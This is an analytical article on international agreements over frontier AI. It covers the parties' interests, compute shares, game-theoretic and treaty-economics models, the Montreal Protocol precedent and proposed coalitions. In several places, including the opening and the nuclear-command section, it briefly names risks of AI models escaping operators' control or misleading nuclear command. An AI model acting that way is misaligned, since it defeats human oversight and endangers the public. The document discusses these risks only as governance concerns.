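# Agreements on frontier AI between states and AI developers with partly aligned interests

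## The parties and what each wants from an agreement

In an agreement on frontier AI, states, AI companies or both accept limits or duties concerning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the development of their successors. Such agreements range from a joint statement of aims to a treaty with inspections. The main parties are the United States, China, the middle powers and the developers, which are the companies that train frontier models. The middle powers are states that have some influence in AI through capital, talent, chips or markets but no leading frontier developer. As of November 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that limits how fast either may advance frontier AI.

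The parties share some fears, such as a model escaping its operators' control or helping a terrorist make a pathogen, but they compete over nearly everything else, including the power and money that frontier AI brings. Their interests are partly aligned if they all prefer some joint outcome to open rivalry but disagree over terms or would gain by cheating. How well this description fits the US and Chinese governments depends a good deal on the issue.

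### What each party wants, fears and can withhold

The US government wants above all to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the administration on AI talks with China, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyber operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view the lead is a safety measure, so any limit that narrows it also makes the United States less safe. Bessent was blunter in May, when he doubted that there would be any AI talks if China were ahead and spoke of writing American practices and values into the rules and then rolling them out to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

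Washington can withhold chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese firms may buy under licence is the H200, its second-tier AI chip. On 16 November the Commerce Department went further with a rule on remote access. Exporters now need a licence when they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This leverage may weaken as Washington uses it. Bessent reported a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 while China builds its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind.

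China wants access to technology, freedom to develop its own, and a say in writing the rules. At the 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). China's leaders fear containment from abroad, but they also worry about AI at home. State security minister Chen Yixin has warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to *Китай отговори*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. The article adds that Beijing keeps domestic control of AI separate from the international race and remains unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

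Beijing's material leverage comes from minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* lists rare earths, gallium, germanium and antimony, and notes that China's suspension of its ban on exporting the last three to the United States was due to end in late November. China can also refuse inspection. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or training processes.

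Middle powers want access to frontier models without becoming subordinate to whoever owns them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes their choice as one between "dependency" and "weakness". Adopting American or Chinese systems exposes a state to data theft, cut-offs and poor terms of trade, but a state that holds back falls behind in its economy and defences. The paper proposes that middle powers pool computing power, talent and data to build frontier models jointly. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to middle powers, since it includes people who left long ago for jobs in California, and nobody knows how many would return.

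Some of these states hold things the leaders need. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwan can hardly use this as leverage against Washington, however, because Trump has held back a roughly $14 billion arms package for the island and called the package a "very good negotiating chip", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Other states can offer or refuse markets, expert-labelled data, and land and power for data centres. But a state worried about access is a weak advocate of strict rules, and Chatham House thinks this worry has already made the middle powers less keen on them.

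Developers want revenue, secrecy and freedom to build. Some also want rules that would let them slow down without losing the market to a rival, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026. Developers fear that their models will be stolen and that they will fall behind competitors, and they can withhold the information regulators need most, about what the models can do. According to Chatham House, governments lack the computing resources, technical staff and legal authority to evaluate proprietary models independently, so they rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access. The problem is worse in the United States than in China, whose labs the institute describes as state-directed.

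### Compute and the American lead

Compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI, is the easiest measure of strength to count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPU clusters are large sets of AI chips working together) and China 15%. Abecassis and colleagues give the European Union 5%. Their chart for October 2025 shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. Those figures total about 1.4 million, but Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The national shares are therefore probably based on a small part of all the chips in use.

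Counting compute by owner instead of location gives somewhat different shares. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts of power. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's count. Neither method includes in China's share the chips that its companies rent from foreign owners in third countries, a gap that the November rule is meant to close.

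The lead in models is much harder to pin down. Bessent put it at three to six months in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Miami Herald. On 26 September Trump claimed "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither man explained how he reached his estimate. Trump's should be treated with some caution because he gave it while explaining why he did not want to open American technology to China. The difference matters for any slowdown because the United States could hardly pause alone with a three-month lead without being overtaken, while an eighteen-month lead would leave time to work on safety.

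### The two governments on slowing down

The US-China dialogue on AI involves no commitment by either government to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent said that the two countries must work together against shared risks while they compete. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the contents of the dialogue: an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

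Trump has gone further in the other direction. DNA India reports that before Xi's visit to Washington in September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that he has called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax". After the visit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and said he was reluctant to add guardrails because the country needed to preserve its leadership. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's official term for AI in general, though elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it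 had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

In September, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The state-backed Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had coupled the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to China and a continued American lead, so Beijing was rejecting terms that would have kept China behind the United States. This does not mean China would refuse a slowdown on equal terms, though no Chinese official has proposed one. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump for coordination against safety risks and a guarantee that AI "always remains under human control", according to the paraphrase in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling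 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Where interests overlap and where they conflict

The parties' interests overlap narrowly, but the overlap covers the worst outcomes. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds four dangers that recur in the laws and guidance of very different states: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous systems. Misuse by third parties is the easiest of these to agree on, because terrorists with a frontier model threaten both the United States and China. In May, Bessent spoke of a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models out of the hands of such groups. Accidents are almost as easy to agree on, and the incident channel addresses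 them.

Loss of control is weaker common ground than the piece suggests when it refers to risks "nobody disputes." The piece itself calls this danger the most debated of the four, and a president who regards warnings of catastrophe as a hoax may be reluctant to join an agreement based on them.

Nuclear command gives the United States and China a reason for restraint that does not depend on who leads in AI. If an AI system penetrates or misleads either country's nuclear command, the resulting war reaches both. Bessent said after the Shenzhen talks that Trump and Xi had agreed on a human role in every military decision that uses AI, and that major operations should never be autonomous. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no written statement from the talks that included this understanding. It also quoted Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying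 that China's army has sought to use AI precisely to decide faster than its adversaries. Waiting for human approval may sacrifice that speed, so even here the shared interest in restraint conflicts with the pursuit of military advantage.

In other areas, the parties' interests plainly conflict. American and Chinese companies want the same customers. Washington sees chip controls as a way to protect its lead, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. The Commerce Department issued its new rule three days before Trump met Xi. Secrecy is the most awkward conflict for drafters, because the information that would prove a developer's compliance may also help a competitor copy its work or an enemy find its weaknesses.

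### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Game theory has two simple models of partly aligned interests. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, each prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. The table ranks the outcomes for one state from 1 (best) to 4 (worst); the other state's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

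| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It races, the other shows restraint | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It shows restraint, the other races | 4 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that expects its rival to hold back can get its best outcome by racing, rather than its second-best. If it expects its rival to race, racing gets it the third-best outcome rather than the worst. Both states therefore race and get their third-best outcome, although both would do better if they held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each state would break it. An agreement has to change how the states rank the outcomes, by making secret racing likely to fail or likely to leave a state worse off for attempting it.

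In the assurance game mutual restraint is stable once both expect it, but so is a mutual race. Confidence decides between them. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the values of the four outcomes, in the order of the table, and *p* the probability that the other side shows restraint. Restraint is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d* and racing *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*, so restraint is the better choice when

*p* > (*c* − *d*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)].

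The more a state loses by cooperating alone (*c* − *d*), the more confident it must be that the other side will cooperate. Inspections and incident alerts help by raising that confidence (*p*). In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation (*a*) pays less than defecting while the other side cooperates (*b*), so no value of *p* is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

Which game a state is in depends mainly on what it expects to happen if it wins the race. If it believes the winner would probably lose control of its own system, it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, and the game is one of assurance. If it expects a controllable system and an advantage that no rival could match, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. In a third game, deadlock, a state prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint because it expects to win, so it has no reason to agree to a slowdown. Trump's public remarks on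 pace fit deadlock better than either game in the table, though leaders also exaggerate their indifference as a bargaining tactic. On incident alerts and terrorist misuse, the two governments look much closer to an assurance game. Treating "AI" as a single game would hide this difference between issues, and the two states may also be in different games on the same issue.

### Forms of agreement

A declaration is a public statement of common aims that creates no legal duty. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. China did not sign it. The Chinese news outlet 界面 reported in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about the declaration the next day, objected to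 closed and exclusive circles in AI.

In a voluntary commitment, a party, usually a developer, promises to act in a particular way without being legally bound to do so. Trump's executive order of June 2026, for example, directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

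An executive understanding is an arrangement between leaders or their officials that needs no legislative vote and that a successor can drop just as easily. The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel are both examples. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced them in a fact sheet after the September summit. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is looser still because it has no agreed text, so the two sides can later disagree about what they accepted.

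A binding treaty creates obligations under international law and, in the United States, requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. No higher authority could compel the parties to obey a treaty, so it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and comply. An informal understanding can suffice in an assurance game if each side trusts the other to keep it, but in a prisoner's dilemma even a ratified treaty will fail unless cheating carries a penalty.

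## What makes joining pay

When some states restrain their frontier AI work and so lower the chance of a catastrophe, every state benefits. States outside the agreement get this benefit without restraining their own work, which economists call free riding. The economist Scott Barrett studied the same problem in treaties on pollution and shared resources in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He used one model that determines a treaty's membership and terms together, and another in which states meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. He concluded from both that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

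### Participation and compliance

Because a treaty has to be self-enforcing, Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* separates participation (whether a state joins) from compliance (whether a member does what it promised). Barrett thinks participation is the harder problem. A member that openly breaks the rules can gain at most what it would gain by behaving like an outsider, so a punishment heavy enough to make staying out unattractive will also deter open violations. States can't punish breaches they haven't noticed, so secret cheating needs other remedies.

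A long list of signatories is weak evidence that a treaty works, because states may all join when it requires very little of them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the UN climate convention, which nearly every country joined and which had perfect compliance but did not require anyone to cut emissions. He argues that a treaty must secure participation, compliance and substantial cuts together, and that negotiators tend to gain one by giving up another. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped industrial countries' emissions, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests and other carbon sinks before they would ratify. These concessions increased participation but made the treaty less effective.

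### An illustration with ten parties

The numbers here are invented to show the logic and are not estimates about AI. Ten identical parties each decide whether to show restraint. A party that shows restraint gives up 3.5 and provides every party, itself included, with a benefit of 1. If *k* parties show restraint, each of them gets *k* − 3.5 and each of the others gets *k*.

A party that showed restraint alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so no party does this alone. If all ten showed restraint, each would have a net gain of 6.5. In a group of *k* members that decides jointly, each member's net gain from restraint is *k* − 3.5, so the group will show restraint only if it has at least four members.

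| Parties showing restraint | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each member gets with a reserved benefit of 2.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

Without the reserved benefit, the stable group size is four. Each member gets 0.5 and each outsider gets 4. A fifth party would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. If a member left, the remaining three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so it would be in their interest to stop, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5. A group of five is not stable because if one member left, the other four would carry on and the leaver would go from 1.5 to 4. With four members, the ten parties together gain 26 out of the 65 they could have had.

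Making restraint more valuable to everyone does not bring more parties in. Suppose each party's restraint gives everyone 2 instead of 1, while the party restraining itself gives up as much as before. Universal restraint is now worth 16.5 to each party, but two parties are enough to make a coalition worthwhile, and a third does better outside (4) than inside (2.5). The stable coalition shrinks from four to two and achieves a fifth of the possible gain instead of two-fifths. Barrett similarly argues, for a different reason, that cooperation is often hardest when the gains are largest. Deterring free riders then takes severe penalties, which would hurt the states imposing them too much for the threat to be credible.

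If members also get a benefit worth *m* that outsiders cannot have, a party that joins *k* − 1 others gets *k* − 3.5 + *m*, compared with *k* − 1 if it stays out. It breaks even at *m* = 2.5. Above that, it gains by joining however many are already inside, so all ten join. The threshold is 2.5 because a party loses 3.5 by restraining itself and gets 1 back from its own restraint. The restraint of the other nine doesn't affect the threshold because a party benefits from it whether or not it joins, which is why a government may sincerely want an agreement to exist and still have no reason to join it.

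The value of membership may also grow with the number of members. If it is worth 0.6 for each fellow member, a fifth party would receive 2.4, slightly too little to make joining worthwhile, and the coalition stays at four members. If two parties joined together, each one's payoff would rise from 4 to 5.5, and everyone else would then join. Barrett describes this pattern for treaties that penalise outsiders. Each state wants to join if enough others do, although supplying the shared benefit remains a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement of this kind has to start with a large enough group or bring states in together.

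### Nordhaus's climate club

A club gives benefits to members that follow common rules and denies them to outsiders. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculated how large that difference would have to be to make joining worthwhile in the case of climate change. In his model, 15 regions choose whether to join. Members must keep their domestic price of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed level, and they charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. He tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff and counted a coalition as stable only if no region or group of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

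With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% brought in every region. At $50, the club needed a 5% tariff to achieve more than 90% of the possible gain, and at $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of being shut out stays the same.

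Nordhaus estimates the tariff's effect on the United States, assuming a carbon price of $25 and that all the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. A 4% tariff turns that loss into a gain of $44.1 billion, because the United States avoids $15.6 billion in trade losses and gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Because members profit from imposing the tariff, their threat to use it is more believable than most sanctions.

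Nordhaus's model, which he presents as an extended example, assumes that outsiders do not retaliate because countries have first amended trade law to forbid it. This assumption would be hard to meet for AI, because China would be an outsider and its control over supplies of rare earths and gallium would make it well able to retaliate.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used penalties of this kind. Its trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also agreed to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals. They could still export technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals, and they could trade with a non-party if they found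 that it complied fully with the protocol's controls and had submitted data to prove it.

Other terms of the Montreal Protocol also encouraged countries to join. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), from 1993 a country had to count its exports to non-parties as part of its own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. The protocol began with 46 ratifications, including those of all the major producers, and became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

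Barrett thinks the threat against outsiders worked because parties had a selfish reason to carry it out. If they cut production but kept trading freely, factories would move to countries outside the treaty. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and he reports that this was enough. He also credits payments to developing countries, which made joining attractive to them and penalties for those that refused fairer.

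It is harder to say how much the trade rules contributed to the success. In a study of those rules, Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the main aim had been to increase membership or to stop industry from relocating. The phase-out also turned out to be fairly cheap. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on sale within five years, and the OECD cites case studies in which many American industries gave up the chemicals faster or at lower cost than predicted. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) argues that the United States adopted this treaty and rejected Kyoto because of the perceived costs and benefits of each. In the ten-party illustration, a party whose restraint costs less than 1 needs no inducement, and the United States may have been in roughly that position on ozone. Nobody has shown that the countries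 leading in frontier AI would give up so little by restraining it.

### What an AI agreement could reserve for members

Everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, whether or not they join. An AI agreement would therefore need enough excludable benefits, which members can withhold from outsiders, to outweigh what each party gives up.

Access to advanced chips is the most obvious incentive to offer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that no state should be able to import them unless an international agency has certified its rules for frontier AI. Suppliers could enforce such a ban because there are so few of them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But unlike Nordhaus's tariff,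 denying chips costs the seller revenue, and the strength of the incentive depends on how much buyers want the chips. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are already allowed to buy. Better chips might appeal more to China, but offering them would mean relaxing controls that the US government regards as protecting its lead.

Developers can also refuse access to their models to those who don't join, until somebody publishes or steals the weights. Access would matter most to middle powers and less to China, which has strong models of its own.

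Restricting market access is the closest equivalent to Nordhaus's tariff on non-members. Members could bar AI services from countries outside the agreement, and the threat would be believable because their own developers would gain customers. The ban would put pressure on companies that want to sell abroad, but it would have little effect on a secret military project, which sells nothing.

Members could withhold safety research and incident warnings from outsiders, but doing so makes little sense. If members don't share a method for preventing loss of control, or don't warn that a model has escaped, an outsider is more likely to have an accident that harms members too. The Montreal Protocol's exception for technology that cuts emissions followed the same reasoning. Members might still withhold research that also makes models more capable, or the technical detail behind a warning. The rest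 is a weak incentive to join, because outsiders can expect to receive it anyway.

Nordhaus's results at different carbon prices suggest how much these benefits would persuade states to accept. Chips and market access might persuade a state to report incidents or allow tests before release, since it would give up little by doing so. A leading state would give up far more by pausing frontier development, and the value of the same chips and markets would not rise to match.

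### Few parties, unequal parties and a single outsider

AI differs from the ten-party illustration in ways that both help and hinder cooperation. One difference that helps is that few parties matter, since the United States and China have most of the world's compute. Barrett notes that two players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate, whereas three or more may not be able to. With only two main parties, neither can count on the other to keep showing restraint alone, so neither has much opportunity to free ride.

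Inequality between states has more mixed effects. In Nordhaus's model, a country acting alone sets its carbon price at the world's total damage multiplied by its own share of world output, so big countries do more without a treaty than small ones. Even so, the world makes only about 12% of the effort it would make under full cooperation. A large state also has more to lose from an AI catastrophe than a small one, but it has the best chance of winning the AI race. These pollution models include no comparable reward for a country that keeps polluting after others stop.

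The prize for racing alone, such as a lasting military advantage, matters because one determined outsider could undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose, in the illustration, that restraint brings each party its benefit of 10 only if all ten take part. A party that left would cut its own payoff from 6.5 to zero, so none would gain by free riding, which makes this an assurance game. If one party values the prize at more than 6.5, however, it stays out, and the other nine lose 6.5 each. Together they could pay it up to 58.5 to join without ending up worse off, but they would have to agree on who pays. Nordhaus warns that such bargains are unstable. If three regions divide a gain of 300 by majority vote, for example, two of them can always replace an equal split with one that gives them 110 each and the third 80.

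*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates of the damage an outsider can do. In its model, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source shrinks as the gap closes. Some rules that reduce the risk from the leader's own systems raise the global risk, because they slow the leader late and let the rival catch up when both have highly capable models. The figures depend on assumed payoffs and a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they better support an argument about the direction of these effects than a forecast of their size.

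In the same model, giving a follower enough chips to match the leader's compute makes secret advances harder to deter. If the follower is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The Montreal Protocol's parties never faced this problem, because a CFC-free refrigerator doesn't help anyone make CFCs. Belfield would add a chip registry and random audits, which would help suppliers track the chips. But a member could leave and keep the chips it had already received, whereas market access lasts only as long as the other members allow it. Chips would therefore encourage members to stay mainly through the prospect of future deliveries.

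## Which states to include

An agreement on frontier AI has to include the states that could build a dangerous model, but those states are rivals, and each one that joins makes the terms harder to settle. A club of like-minded states can decide quickly. However, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that starting without certain countries can make it harder to enlist them later.

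The table compares universal membership with four possible founding groups. Its last column shows the largest share of computing power each could cover, based on Epoch AI's rough national shares for May 2025.

| Founding group | Who is in | What members get | How it treats outsiders | What would break it | Compute covered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Engagement club | The United States, China and others that accept the rules | Shared technology or a joint project | They go without, but may join | A member uses what it receives to overtake the rest | 100% |
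| Allied group | The United States and states it trusts | Chips, models and secure supplies | They can't buy the best chips | The United States stops sharing, or China catches up | 85% |
| US-China core | The two leading powers | Warnings and mutual restraint | They adopt the rules later | Either power expects to win a race | 90% |
| Middle powers first | States without a leading developer | Pooled resources and bargaining power | It invites or pressures them to join | The superpowers ignore it or make separate deals | 10% |
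| Universal | Every UN member | A say in the rules | Nobody is outside | A leading power refuses binding terms | 100% |

### Clubs that admit rivals

An engagement club admits rivals and relies on contact and membership benefits to get them to accept common rules. The most similar proposals for AI have other names.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a competition over technologies whose benefits go to the state that deploys them and whose risks fall on everyone. They find that the competitors can sometimes make a self-enforcing pact. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares its discoveries in other kinds. The laggard has a reason to keep its word as long as it expects to receive more discoveries.

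Stafford and Trager find that when technological pre-eminence is worth a great deal, this bargain can prevent a race between two rivals only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. To see one reason why a small gap can be a problem, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the laggard and that the leader can safely share discoveries worth 20. A laggard with a 10% chance of winning would accept, because it gives up an expected prize of 10 and receives 20. With a 30% chance, it would be giving up 30, so it would refuse. (The danger of the race itself would make the laggard readier to settle in either case.) If the laggard is hopelessly far behind, the leader has little reason to offer it anything.

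China may be too close behind the United States for such a pact. Bessent estimates that the American lead is three to six months, which would give China a fair chance of winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the lead is a year or more, as Trump estimates, a pact would be more feasible.

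With AI, it is also hard to separate the forbidden technology from the shared one. A nuclear supplier can provide medical isotopes without sharing its enrichment technology. But a frontier model that helps design drugs may also help design a pathogen, and chips that run hospital software can also be used to train the next model. The leader would have to offer things the laggard values but that do little to close the gap, such as finished applications or safety-testing methods. These may not be enough to persuade the laggard to show restraint.

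*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, posted on an online forum, goes further and proposes that the rivals join a single AI programme under multilateral oversight. It argues that the first state or coalition with an AI able to dominate militarily, economically or in cyberspace would threaten all the others, either by coercing them or by losing control of the system. States will probably recognise only in hindsight that someone has reached this point, so a state that expects to lose the race has a reason to attack early, possibly with nuclear weapons. If the rivals build the system together, none of them has to guess how close another is to having it.

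That reassurance holds only if no member runs a second project at home, so a shared programme needs much the same inspections as an agreement covering separate programmes. A shared programme would also teach each side's engineers the other's methods. Belfield rules out admitting adversaries to a joint frontier project because he thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be unacceptably high.

The United States and China were among some thirty countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit in November 2023, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The signatories agreed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They reserved no benefits for members and set no limits that anyone could break, so the declaration is weak evidence that rival states would join a club with real rules.

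WAICO, China's proposed AI organisation, also has open membership. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts it with Western clubs, whose members already share certain values before they discuss AI. Beijing instead talks about openness, equality, respect for sovereignty and development. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 uses the same language, and the paper scores it 1 out of 1 for breadth of membership but 1 out of 5 for formal structure. The EU's AI Act scores 0.33 for breadth and 5 for structure. An engagement club would need high scores on both, and nothing on the paper's list comes close. Narrow membership doesn't guarantee formal structure either, since the statement on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies scores 0.40 for breadth and 1 for structure.

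The most immediate obstacle to an engagement club is that Trump doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, as VOA reports. Without some sharing, the club has little to attract China, the rival it most needs.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes starting with allies and excluding rivals. Ryan (2026) examines the proposal in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute. Democracies would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips and semiconductor technology with trusted partners, and restrict their adversaries' access. Universal participation would come later, if at all. At home, governments would require independent tests of models above a compute threshold. They could block or reverse a release if assessors found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological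 weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three.

This is a well-designed incentive to join, because the members together make nearly all of the best chips and can withhold them from non-members. Each government would also have some assurance that strict tests at home would not simply shift the market to an ally with laxer ones.

Ryan objects that the dangers extend beyond the coalition. A pathogen designed with a frontier model would spread to both members and non-members. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and a closed group can inspect only its own laboratories. He adds that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Amodei's essay mentions the developing world once, as a possible recipient of benefits, although its weak health systems and cyber defences leave it badly exposed.

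The point about inspection is the hardest for the coalition to answer. Chip controls can slow an outsider, but members learn little from them about what it does with the chips it has. Ryan's nuclear precedent helps his case less. He cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an institution built for rivals as well as friends. It was, but the United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it between themselves, and France and China joined only in 1992. He also concedes that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early, but it also shows that a broad negotiation can lose years of work when one large state refuses.

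Excluding China could also push it to develop AI faster. Beijing has already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown that would keep China behind. If China concludes that the coalition wants to keep it behind permanently, each new restriction gives it another reason to race, and the members would then find it harder to slow down.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a joint project for the allied group as well as common rules. The United States and its allies would buy the next generation of AI chips together, build a cluster on American soil and train frontier models there in partnership with private companies. He suggests Britain, the Netherlands or France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as partners. Members would use the models through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country would hold secured copies of the weights.

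The project would start with a pilot. If that went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else for a set period. Companies could still train smaller models or build on the shared one, but they would have to join to work at the frontier, so no government would need to ban private frontier training.

Belfield compares this partnership with a corporate project and a purely national one. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, but coming last on feasibility is a serious weakness. The partnership would have to persuade American companies, which already lead the field, to give up separate frontier work.

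Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and consult its allies, who would have less say than might be expected from the money they contribute. He considers decisions by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted according to contributions, but thinks each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft that several countries paid for and whose most advanced capabilities go to the United States first.

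He also mentions the less encouraging case of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no part in its decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the weapon. An ally considering an AI partnership would be wise to ask what it could take with it if it left. With the cluster in America and Americans running its security, it might be able to take very little.

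Allies would have the most influence before they paid. Belfield wants members to fund each new cluster separately, roughly every one or two years, which would give them regular chances to refuse. They could also threaten to build their own clusters. The Netherlands and East Asia have much of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap energy. Belfield calls that option second-best, mainly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China.

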